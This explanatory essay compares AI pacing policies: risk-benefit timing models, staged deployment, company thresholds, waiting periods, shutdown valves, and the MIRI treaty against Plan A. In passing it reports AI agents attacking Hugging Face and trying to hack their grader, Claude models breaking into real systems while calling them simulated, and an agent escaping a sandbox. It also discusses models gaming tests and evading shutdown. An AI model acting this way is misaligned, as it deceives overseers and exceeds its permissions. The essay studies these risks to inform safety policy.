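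A halt avoids this problem because it limits how capable AI systems become. Once capabilities stop increasing, safety work can only help. So anyone who accepts the four premises has a strong reason to prefer a halt, with safety work continuing on existing systems, to a slowdown in which safety work enables developers to build the next model. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware as possible consequences, but leave the policy question open.

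Even if failure is not certain, a safety measure can make an accident with a given system less likely while encouraging a company to build a more dangerous one. Small failures can also help by alarming people early. The attack on Hugging Face, which killed nobody, was one of Amodei's two reasons for calling for a slowdown.

### How long is it worth waiting?

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk is worth taking for the benefits of AI. The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a world that can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of running it raises everybody's consumption by a rate *g*, and carries a chance *δ* of killing everyone. Let *v* be the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as *δ* × *v* is less than *g*, so people should stop when

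*v* = *g* / *δ*

In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 by the usual estimates, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6. As people get richer, *v* rises, because they have more to lose by dying and extra money matters less to them.

Suppose AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year, a rate Jones chose to be generous to AI, and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk of extinction, a figure he calls "completely made up". The ratio of growth to risk, *g* / *δ*, is then 10, and people should run the AI until *v* reaches 10. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, that takes 40 years, over which consumption rises 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead, *g* / *δ* is only 5, already below *v*'s starting value of 6, and people should switch the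 AI off immediately.

The result also changes sharply if extra income matters so much less to people as they grow richer that even infinite wealth could add only a limited amount to their wellbeing. Under one standard version of this assumption, with a yearly risk of 1 per cent, it is best to stop after four and a half years, when the total risk has reached 4 per cent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which a sufficiently cautious planner accepts very little risk of extinction however much AI speeds up growth.

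This first calculation treats AI as a state risk, which builds up for as long as people use it. Jones also considers a step risk, which people face once, when they adopt the AI. On the same cautious assumption about wealth, people should accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent in return for 10 per cent growth, and only about 7 per cent in return for infinite consumption. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years instead of 100, the acceptable risk with 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. Longer life makes such a difference because people are then risking years of life to gain more of them.

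Jones leaves delay out of these calculations, but remarks that people might do best to wait until they can't lower the risk any further and then decide. In the invented cases above, the falling risk drops below a limit of 29 per cent in about four years, but the risk with a floor of 30 per cent never does, so in that case the AI should not be built.

A later paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), models a risk with the same kind of floor, but the risk falls with spending rather than with time. In his main example, the risk starts at 1 per cent and no amount of spending can remove half of it. Reducing the other half is still worth about 16 per cent of national income each year for a decade, even if future generations count for nothing. He estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its income to deal with Covid-19. On these figures,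 slowing AI down without spending much more on safety would waste much of the time gained.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks how long people should wait before building superintelligence. He considers only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that they will live another 40 years on average without superintelligence and another 1,400 with it, if all goes well. The second figure is the life expectancy of people who kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for ever. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that would otherwise be fatal. On these assumptions, if the only choice were between building it now and never building it, building it would raise average life expectancy as long as the chance of everyone dying was below 97 per cent.

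If safety research steadily lowers the risk, it may be better to wait. The best delay, *t*, is

*t* = (1 / *r*) × ln[ *p* (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

Here *p* is the risk today, *r* is the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ is the yearly death rate now (1 in 40), *m*₁ is the death rate after a success (1 in 1,400), and ln is the natural logarithm. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, people should go ahead at once. With a risk of 50 per cent that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent.

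The same formula gives a delay of about 8.8 years for the falling risk in the table above, after which people would go ahead at a risk of 15 per cent. If the formula is adapted to a risk that cannot fall below a certain level, it gives a delay of about five years and a risk of 40 per cent. Waiting longer would make the transition safer, but on these assumptions too many people would die of other causes before they could benefit.

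Few people would accept a 40 per cent chance that everyone dies, and the result depends heavily on the assumptions. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these delays for a starting risk of 50 per cent:

| Yearly fall in the risk | All years of life count equally | Later years count 3% less for each year of delay | Later years count less, but life is twice as good after success |
|---|---|---|---|
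| None | Build at once | Never build | Build at once |
| 1% | Build at once | 29.1 years | Build at once |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years |

If research does not reduce the risk, a fairly small change in how much people care about the distant future can switch the answer from building superintelligence at once to never building it. If research reduces the risk quickly, people who differ on this get roughly the same answer, which is to wait a few years. The result also depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would let people live to 1,400. If it added only 20 years to their lives, the highest acceptable risk in the simple choice between now and never would fall from 97 per cent to 33 per cent.

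The most serious omission is future generations. Extinction would prevent all of them from existing, while a delay of a few decades would do them very little harm. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future generations count, even a very long delay can be justified when it lowers the risk of extinction. He says the new paper is one part of the picture and does not support any particular policy by itself. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. The charge is only partly fair, since a nine-year wait is about as long as the slowdown in Plan A.

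In a later part of the paper, Bostrom allows the speed of safety research to vary. He expects research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because they can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. In many of his examples, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching that point quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years.

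That plan works only if people can safely study the system before releasing it. Advocates of a shutdown deny that this is possible, arguing that a superintelligence might escape or manipulate its developers as soon as it was running, so a pause after that point would come too late. Today's agents are far weaker than the systems Bostrom has in mind, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was testing them.

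## What options lie between a slowdown and a shutdown?

A slowdown would still end in catastrophe if advanced AI cannot be controlled, and a shutdown would needlessly give up the benefits of AI if it can. People who do not know whether control is possible could instead let development proceed in steps, allowing each step only after evidence that the last one was safe. This policy is called staged deployment, though it can apply to building a system as well as releasing it.

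Under the rule, developers at capability level *n* may move to level *n* + 1 only if the evidence they gathered at level *n* meets a standard set in advance. Otherwise they stay at level *n*.

Staged deployment differs from most of what people call pacing. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, define pacing as moderating when AI above a given level of capability is developed, so the next level still comes and only its date changes. Leicht describes going faster when people are comfortable with security and slower when they are not. Staged deployment amounts to a slowdown if good evidence takes six months to gather at each level, but it becomes a halt if the evidence never arrives.

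| Policy | If AI can be controlled | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown on a fixed schedule | Development continues, more slowly | Catastrophe, later |
| Shutdown | No catastrophe, but people lose the benefits | No catastrophe |
| Staged deployment | Development continues as evidence arrives | Development stops, unless the tests pass a system they should have failed |

Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI above a certain level is uncontrollable. If it is deployed on a fixed schedule, they face a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under staged deployment, a catastrophe also requires the tests to pass an uncontrollable system. If the tests do this one time in fifty, the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent, and if they do it one time in two, it is 25 per cent. So a person who is unsure about control can consistently refuse to demand a shutdown today, provided they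 trust the tests and would accept a halt if evidence of control did not come. Somebody who is certain that AI is uncontrollable gains nothing from staged deployment, because any system that passed the tests would have passed by mistake.

Amodei comes close to this position. He rejects stopping partly because he believes people can build AI safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop" (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). To turn this into a staged rule, he would have to state what evidence would lead the company to stop and who outside the company would judge that evidence.

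### Conditional pauses and company thresholds

In the 2023 debate on pausing AI, some favoured a conditional pause, which would begin only when a model scored too high on standard tests of dangerous abilities. One test under discussion was whether an AI agent could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Regulators might make a developer stop once its agent could do 80 per cent of the necessary subtasks with 80 per cent reliability. The developer could continue only after producing enough evidence that the danger would not arise.

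Supporters preferred a pause that began when a model looked dangerous to an immediate one, mainly because researchers would then have more capable models to study. It would also be easier to agree on, since nobody would have to give up anything they are already doing, and most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous AI. Supporters admitted that it shared the drawbacks of the six-month pause, but thought these less harmful than carrying on with a model that looked dangerous.

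Governments did not adopt the idea, but some companies wrote their own versions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 listed the safeguards required at each level of capability and committed the company to pause if its models became too capable for the safeguards it had in place. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the company had early evidence in August 2026 that a coming model, Astra, might reach the framework's "Critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI responded by strengthening the security of its research systems, its monitoring of models' reasoning and its alignment research.

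Such policies are unreliable because the company writes the standard, runs the tests and can change either. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. A company that stops alone bears all the losses from stopping while its rivals carry on, so the commitment is hardest to keep when a pause is needed.

Companies sometimes hold back voluntarily. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). OpenAI's leaders said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the first phase of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to develop better safeguards, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's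 internal safety efforts*. Lifland estimates that a delay of this kind, with other research continuing, postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. The estimate comes from a model of AI progress that relies on many guesses, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low, but it would have to be many times too low for such a six-week delay to matter much.

### Amodei's evaluators, waits and blocks

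In September, Amodei suggested that every frontier company give a team of independent evaluators roughly the access that an employee has. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. There is a precedent in banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own staff. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators. They make it harder for a company to pass a threshold in secret, but they have no power to stop it.

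In November Amodei added a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. An official agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei calls the waiting period a "control rod", after the rods that slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

It is easy to overestimate how much time this would gain. Suppose a company trains a better model every two months and has to wait two months before using each one for research. Its researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is slightly worse, so they would lose only the difference between the two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculated that 60-day waits would delay superintelligence by about four months in total. Lifland expects waits of 60 to 90 days to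 delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates rest on the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent, but both are well below the extra year or two that Amodei himself hoped for.

Anthropic has committed to trying a shorter wait, of 14 days after training each new frontier model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was nearly speechless at the figure. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate today's models from a dangerous one, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days at most.

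A waiting period counts as staged deployment only if somebody tests the model during that time and can extend the wait when the results are bad. Otherwise, the company can use the model after 60 or 90 days, whatever anyone has found.

Amodei's last measure would let governments block the release, training or internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. This goes further than Anthropic's position in June, when the company asked for governments to have authority over deployments, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Amodei wants officials to follow a set procedure so that they cannot make arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable given the current science of risk assessment, but supports the power because companies would otherwise judge their own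 activities.

When the evidence is unclear, development continues if a government may block a model only after finding that the risk is unacceptable, but it stops if a company must first show that its safeguards are good enough. Only the second kind of rule is staged in the full sense. Amodei's essay combines elements of both, since he would also have governments block models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

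### A limit measured against people

On 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published a memo titled *People must remain in control of the future*. They call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

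Unlike most proposals, Altman and Brockman's memo does not treat a well-aligned AI as safe to build. Even with perfect alignment, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *AI leaders beg*). They therefore want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

One proposed measure of progress is perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If the probability is one in five, the perplexity is 5, so a lower score means better prediction. Developers can calculate perplexity continuously during training, so a limit on it could in principle interrupt training before anybody lets the model act.

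Perplexity is a poor measure of how far AI exceeds people. For years, language models have predicted text better than people do while remaining worse at many other things. Later stages of training can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so it could become more dangerous without its perplexity improving. A limit based on perplexity would need to be combined with other tests.

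The memo does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen to a company that did not. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the memo a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That fairly describes what the memo would change immediately. But its principle puts the burden of proof on the company, which makes it stricter than a power to block models that officials have found dangerous.

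| Proposal | What triggers a stop | Who decides | If a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional pause | A model does too well at standard tests of dangerous ability | Regulators | Nothing more capable until the developer shows that the danger will not arise |
| Company thresholds | A model reaches a listed capability before its safeguards are ready | The company | The company holds back, or changes its policy |
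| Embedded evaluators | Nothing by itself | Evaluators report, and others decide | The evaluators make the failure known |
| Waiting period | Each significantly more capable model | The calendar, unless an agency extends the wait | The agency may keep the model out of AI research for longer |
| Government blocks | Unacceptable risk, or capability that has outrun safety | Officials, by a set procedure | They forbid release, training or internal use |
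| Limits relative to people | The next threshold, without proven safeguards | Not stated | Not stated |

### Stages of release and stages of building

Placing the test just before public release, as regulators do with medicines, would miss harm that an AI model can do earlier. Unlike a drug in storage, a model is active before the public sees it, because its developers train it, test it and use it in their own research. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, as were the Claude models that broke into outside systems, so a rule about public release would not have prevented these incidents.

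An unreleased model's discoveries can also be dangerous. On the day of Amodei's essay, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards. The attack needs more computing power than anyone can practically use, but a more useful attack would also have existed without any release. VandeHei and Allen also report that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. If those employees are right, a test before release would keep these models from the public, but the companies would still use them to build the next ones.

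In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) imagines a magic box that always reports correctly whether releasing a given model would directly cause harm. Even with the box, blocking only harmful releases would be a mistake. A rival might steal a blocked model, or its recipe, and release it anyway. Companies would have less reason to release models or to run them on risky tests, so the public might not realise how capable AI had become.

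Building models in stages addresses these dangers but requires harder judgements. Testers can examine a finished model before its release, but before training begins they have to predict from level *n* what a model at level *n* + 1 will be like. The conditional pause of 2023 avoided this prediction by testing each model after training, so the first model to fail would already exist.

Checks during training are an option between the two. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score. Ideally, the documents would amount to safety cases as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. OpenAI treats that as a distant aim because each new level of capability brings unexpected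 complications.

### Can anyone see the threshold coming?

Carlsmith argues that safe development depends on the ability to build each new level of AI capability safely, to judge how risky it is, and to hold back. Staged deployment can do without the first ability for a while, because it stops when the next level can't be built safely, but it still needs the other two.

Those who want to stop AI immediately argue that no one will recognise the threshold in time. Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour near the Grand Canyon, in fog so thick that you can hardly see your hand. He first said that Amodei wants to slow down to 50, when the only sensible thing is to stop the car. After reading the November proposals, he thought 85 would have been a fairer figure.

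Whether slowing down in fog is enough depends on how far the driver can see and how far the car travels before it stops. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 70 metres to stop from 90 kilometres an hour, under 30 metres from 50, and about 3 metres from 10. Slowing to 50 is therefore enough if the driver can see 40 metres ahead, but no speed is safe if the driver cannot see past the bonnet.

There are good reasons to think that AI's dangers are hard to foresee. The smooth curves forecasters rely on do not measure the abilities that matter most, and a new training method could make progress jump. Testers mostly look for dangers they already know about, such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. Yet someone playing chess against a much stronger player can be sure of losing without being able to predict the winning move.

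A worldwide halt could easily take years to arrange, because the US government would have to decide on it, reach an agreement with China and bring in other countries. The United States could stop sooner by itself, but only for about as long as its lead in AI lasted. Meanwhile, stopping gets harder as AI companies grow richer, manufacturers make more chips and other businesses come to depend on AI. Westover adds that the means of stopping may turn out to be weaker than expected, and that other countries have little reason to believe a company's promise to stop later.

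Defenders of staging can reply that both distances are partly a matter of choice. Regulators can set the trigger well short of the estimated danger, such as at the first signs that an agent can copy itself rather than when it does so reliably. They can also keep the steps between models small. If a new model is only slightly more capable than one researchers have studied for a year, most of what they learned should still apply. Governments can shorten the stopping distance by passing the laws, training the inspectors and locating the chips before a halt is needed.

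This reply is good if capability rises fairly smoothly, but weaker if a small improvement can suddenly bring a dangerous ability. The incidents of 2026 are not reassuring, because they surprised Anthropic despite its checks before release.

The rule still applies when nobody can tell whether the next step crosses the threshold, because the evidence has then not met the standard and developers must stay where they are. Westover believes that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. If that is true, applying staged deployment honestly would halt frontier development at once. Westover fears that instead, with vague standards and enormous pressure to continue, auditors would approve confusing safety cases and companies would carry on much as before, now with official approval.

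One response is to slow development now in ways that do not depend on any test. Westover suggests barring companies from using a model for AI research until it is six months old, or severely limiting the computing power they spend on such research. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15 per cent cap on that computing power, starting in January 2027, would delay rapid self-improvement by about a year. They do not think this is enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the year to arrange something more durable. Part of the year could go into making better tests, because a staged rule cannot work without them.

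### What if a model behaves differently under test?

For several years Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and reduced pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The tests measured emissions accurately, but the results were almost worthless as evidence about normal driving.

Volkswagen's engineers cheated on purpose, but an AI model could come to behave like their cars without anyone intending it. If training rewards good behaviour during tests, and the model can tell when it is being tested, it may learn to behave well only then. Something closer to the reverse happened at Anthropic, where Claude attacked real systems while writing that they were simulated. In either case, test results depend on what the model takes its situation to be. The agents at OpenAI went further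 and tried to break into the program that graded their work.

A hypothetical example shows how much this matters. Suppose one in ten models tested is dangerous and every safe model passes.

| Dangerous models that the test catches | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous | Chance of passing at least one dangerous model in ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 9 in 10 | 1.1% | 10% |
| 5 in 10 | 5.3% | 42% |
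| None | 10% | 65% |

Even the good test in the top row leaves a considerable risk over ten stages, because each stage is another chance for a dangerous model to pass. Smaller steps help developers anticipate what comes next, but they also require more tests, so they reduce the total risk only if each step is correspondingly less dangerous.

Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by driving its cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment in the back. AI evaluators can likewise watch how models behave in real use, starting with uses where mistakes do little damage. They can also make tests harder to recognise, though this gets more difficult as models get better at detecting small clues.

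It is more promising to combine behavioural tests with other evidence. Evaluators who work inside a company can examine how it trained a model, and might find that the training rewarded deception even if the model never deceived them. Researchers can try to interpret a model's internal workings. Early on, developers can also assume the worst about a model's aims and base their safety case on showing that it lacks the ability to do serious harm. Its abilities are easier to establish than its aims, because developers can train it hard on a dangerous task and see how well it does. The model might still hide what it can do, but it would have to keep doing so while training rewarded it for doing better.

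A safety case can rest on a model's inability to cause a catastrophe only until the model could cause one if it tried. After that, the case has to show that the model will not try, and Westover's complaint about the present state of the science applies most strongly here. A staged rule could therefore allow development up to about that point with reasonable confidence, but further development would have to wait for better methods.

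### Would it still be possible to stop?

If a model fails its test, somebody has to be able to switch it off. Conitzer's 2026 conference paper *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* explains why this may be difficult. A robot whose only aim is to fetch coffee cannot fetch it after someone has switched it off, so a sufficiently capable robot would have a reason to disable the switch, even if it did not fear death or care about itself. In one experiment, researchers rewarded game-playing programs for finding new things, and the programs learned to avoid dying in the game because death sent them back to the start, which they had already seen.

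Any plan to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities and switch off those that exceed a limit could fail, because a system over the limit may already be able to prevent people from switching it off.

Conitzer explores an unusual design in which the AI's main goal is to be switched off, and its second goal, for when it cannot achieve the first, is to do useful work. Developers place the AI in a deliberately weak sandbox inside another that is as strong as they can make it, and put an off switch between the two. An AI that cannot get out of the inner sandbox does its work, while one capable enough to be worrying gets out, reaches the switch and turns itself off.

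The inner sandbox needs an exit for every ability that would worry its designers. If they fear that an AI could gain free internet access, they might set up a web page that switches it off when it visits. If they fear manipulation, they might use puzzles about what other people are thinking and let out any AI that solves them. This would also help with testing, because an AI trying to reach the switch has no reason to hide its abilities.

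Conitzer acknowledges that this could go wrong in several ways. The AI might make sure it was off by blowing up the world, or first create other AIs to guarantee that nobody turned it back on. Designers might overlook a dangerous ability and provide no exit for it. And if the AI did switch itself off, its owners might proceed despite what amounts to a failed test, repeatedly strengthening the inner sandbox and restarting the AI until they had a dangerous system that could no longer reach the switch.

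The scheme also assumes that developers can give an AI the goal they choose, but training may produce a different goal that looks the same in every situation they check. Developers who could reliably give an AI a chosen goal would already have solved a large part of the alignment problem. Conitzer recommends the valve as an addition to other safeguards, which seems right. It may be useful if it works, but nobody should build a more dangerous system because of it.

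A simpler reply is that staged deployment does not usually require people to overpower a machine. To stay at level *n*, they have to refrain from building level *n* + 1, which cannot resist because it does not exist. Before going further, developers should have to show, among other things, that people can still switch off the current systems. At present they probably can, as OpenAI did with its agents in July once it had noticed the attacks. But this reply assumes that developers stop before the threshold, so it depends on how well they can recognize that they are approaching it.

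People may also become unwilling to stop. Conitzer considers a powerful AI that never manages to switch itself off and is so helpful that people come to depend on it. They might then keep it running even if they began to doubt its safety, and its makers would have strong financial reasons to encourage them.

For now, the companies hold almost all the power to stop. They signed a voluntary accord at the White House at the end of September, but Amodei wrote in November that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". VandeHei and Allen pointed out that eleven weeks had passed since his first essay without any new laws or real enforcement.

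## Would a shutdown or a managed slowdown hold up better?

A law in one country does not bind companies in another. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. The most detailed shutdown plan and the most detailed slowdown plan therefore both begin with an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries then join.

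In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at MIRI published a draft treaty that would stop AI development, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends Plan A, under which development continues while both countries monitor it. The group calls Plan A "the least bad plan we currently know of" and does not present it as a forecast.

### What the treaty would forbid

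Training an AI model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, and more operations generally make a more capable model. The treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so the treaty would ban training an equally capable model the same way, but people could keep using R1. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody knows what scale of training would produce a dangerous system.

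The talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* explains that countries in the treaty will want to check for themselves that others are obeying the rules. Checking is practical because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which only a few factories make. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity use, short-notice inspections and whistleblowers. Anyone with more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take roughly two to five years of continuous work to perform 10²⁴ operations.

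The treaty's most controversial part is a ban on some research. As algorithms improve, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without needing approval. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the operations needed about sevenfold.

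They would therefore forbid research that makes general AI more capable or would help people evade the inspections, but exempt narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think it is feasible here because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, few enough for inspectors to interview.

The ban would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might require several things before lifting it, including a field of alignment research with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong protection against misuse, and a cautious development project under worldwide monitoring. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, and that it is easier to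 end a long halt early than to extend a short one.

### What Plan A would allow

Scott Alexander, who wrote a small part of Plan A, describes it more fully in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). In the scenario, the US government realises in the late 2020s that it has no control over where AI is heading, and proposes joint regulation to China. China agrees, partly because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. The scenario is explicitly optimistic about the United States, which makes only good decisions, while other countries pursue their own interests and cheat when it benefits them.

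The two governments take control of the supply of new chips, find existing ones and move them into data centres that the other side can audit. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. In their summary of an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

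The plan would make AI research public but keep the finished models under guard. *Total research transparency would be nice* quotes this passage from it: "We'll agree to let each other see all the AI research." Each country would regulate its own companies, and the others could object when a rule was too lax, because they could see both the research and the rules.

Both countries then raise a shared limit on AI capability at the same rate. After about five years, AI reaches the level of the best human experts, and the limit stays there while these AIs work on alignment and many other problems. They run in data centres whose outside connections are so slow that copying an AI out would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them, so the safety case at this stage doesn't depend on their having good aims. Alexander accepts that these safeguards would not contain a superintelligence.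 Developers build one only when they are very confident of its alignment. In the scenario, that takes another five years, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

Plan S, the project's alternative, replaces this managed development with a halt. Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, is most sympathetic to a version in which the halt lasts at least three to five years and development then resumes much more slowly than under Plan A. That halt is far shorter than the one Scher and colleagues have in mind, and some arguments against a thirty-year shutdown are much weaker against a five-year one.

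### How long would an agreement last?

Lifland thinks Plan S would be a big improvement on anything less than an international agreement, but he prefers Plan A because agreements can fail. He estimates a roughly 35 to 40 per cent chance that an international deal dissolves or becomes badly impaired within five years, and stresses that the estimate is very uncertain.

To extend this to longer periods, suppose the deal is equally likely to fail in every year. If *d* is the yearly chance of failure, the chance that the deal lasts *t* years is (1 − *d*)ᵗ. Lifland's estimate leaves a 60 to 65 per cent chance that it lasts five years, so *d* is about 8 to 10 per cent. The chance that it lasts ten years is then 36 to 42 per cent, and the chance that it lasts thirty years is about 5 to 8 per cent.

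The constant rate is an assumption made for illustration. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* gives the project's own estimate of the chance of serious decline in the first ten years as about 50 per cent, compared with 58 to 64 per cent at the constant rate. Combined with Lifland's figure for the first five years, this estimate implies that the yearly risk falls to about 4 or 5 per cent in the next five. If the risk stayed at that level, the deal would have roughly a one-in-five chance of lasting thirty years.

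The risk could fall as AI improves. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, says that AI will be of little help in enforcing the deal at first but should become much more useful later. In the scenario, reliable lie detection eventually makes cheating very hard, because anyone who refuses to be tested needs an excuse. This would favour Plan A, since a shutdown stops governments from developing better AI to protect the agreement. Lifland guesses that a deal is somewhat more likely to fail under Plan S for this reason, but he isn't confident, because rapid AI progress could also upset the balance between the countries.

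Past treaties offer limited guidance. New START, the 2010 treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, was "a hollow shell" from February 2023, when Russia suspended it, until it expired in February 2026, according to the Atlantic Council (2026). Lifland's estimate counts such serious impairment as failure, alongside outright collapse. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only about two years after it took effect, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. One supporter of Plan A, who helped run several war games of an AI agreement, reported that the agreement often broke down.

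If an agreement may end at any time, it matters what people have achieved by then. Lifland compares the two plans after three years. Under Plan A, people have already used improved AIs to do a great deal of alignment research and to make better decisions. Under Plan S, they have gained three valuable years but got much less useful work out of AI. He argues that if time is limited, it is better to let capabilities grow for as long as people can be highly confident that doing so is safe.

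This is a strong argument against a plan that must hold for thirty years before it achieves anything, but it also counts against Plan A. At the constant rate, Plan A's deal is more likely than not to fail before superintelligence arrives in its tenth year, and the project's own estimate puts the chance at 50%. Lifland also assumes that people can safely get useful alignment work from AIs as capable as the best human experts. Advocates of a shutdown think this is the most dangerous part of the plan.

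### Is "don't train" an easier rule to keep?

One reply to Lifland reduced Plan S to a single rule: nobody trains a new AI until there is a very strong consensus that it is a good idea. Plan A requires officials to decide repeatedly what counts as safe while the training of more powerful systems continues. The reply added that nobody knows how to write regulations that reliably distinguish a good safety case from a bad one, and that Plan A makes sense only if governments are surprisingly competent.

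A shutdown is easier to inspect than Plan A because the inspector only needs to know whether a group of chips is training a large new model or running an old one. Under Plan A, the inspector must also establish whether the new model is below the agreed ceiling, whether its developers used permitted methods, and whether the evidence of its safety is sound. Two honest inspectors could easily disagree about the safety evidence, and a government that wanted to bend the rules could use that disagreement as an excuse. It would not have that excuse under a shutdown, where the training run itself is forbidden.

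The comparison is closer for the treaty that MIRI actually drafted. It allows approved training between its two limits, and inspectors would have to check that nobody used new algorithms in those runs. Under its research ban, officials would also have to decide which mathematics contributes to general AI and which only improves a self-driving car. Still, most of these judgements are about what people are doing, whereas under Plan A officials must also predict what a new kind of system will do.

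Supporters of a shutdown also argue that it stays further from the critical threshold. Under Plan A, one serious mistake about a model as able as the best human experts could have irreversible consequences. Under a shutdown, officials might wrongly approve a model slightly better than today's, but they would probably have a chance to correct the mistake. Lifland agrees that the initial halt is harder to get wrong than Plan A, and that Plan A carries a greater risk of someone misjudging how fast to go. If the risk of the deal failing were very low, he would consider the two plans close in value, with Plan S perhaps better.

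Another person who replied to Lifland doubted that dozens of developers would apply Plan A's safety methods properly every time for many years. They also doubted that the plan would help much, because in their view alignment research is not held back by the kinds of work that AI does well or soon will. If that is right, a deal that collapses after three years of Plan A leaves people with more dangerous AI and little progress on alignment.

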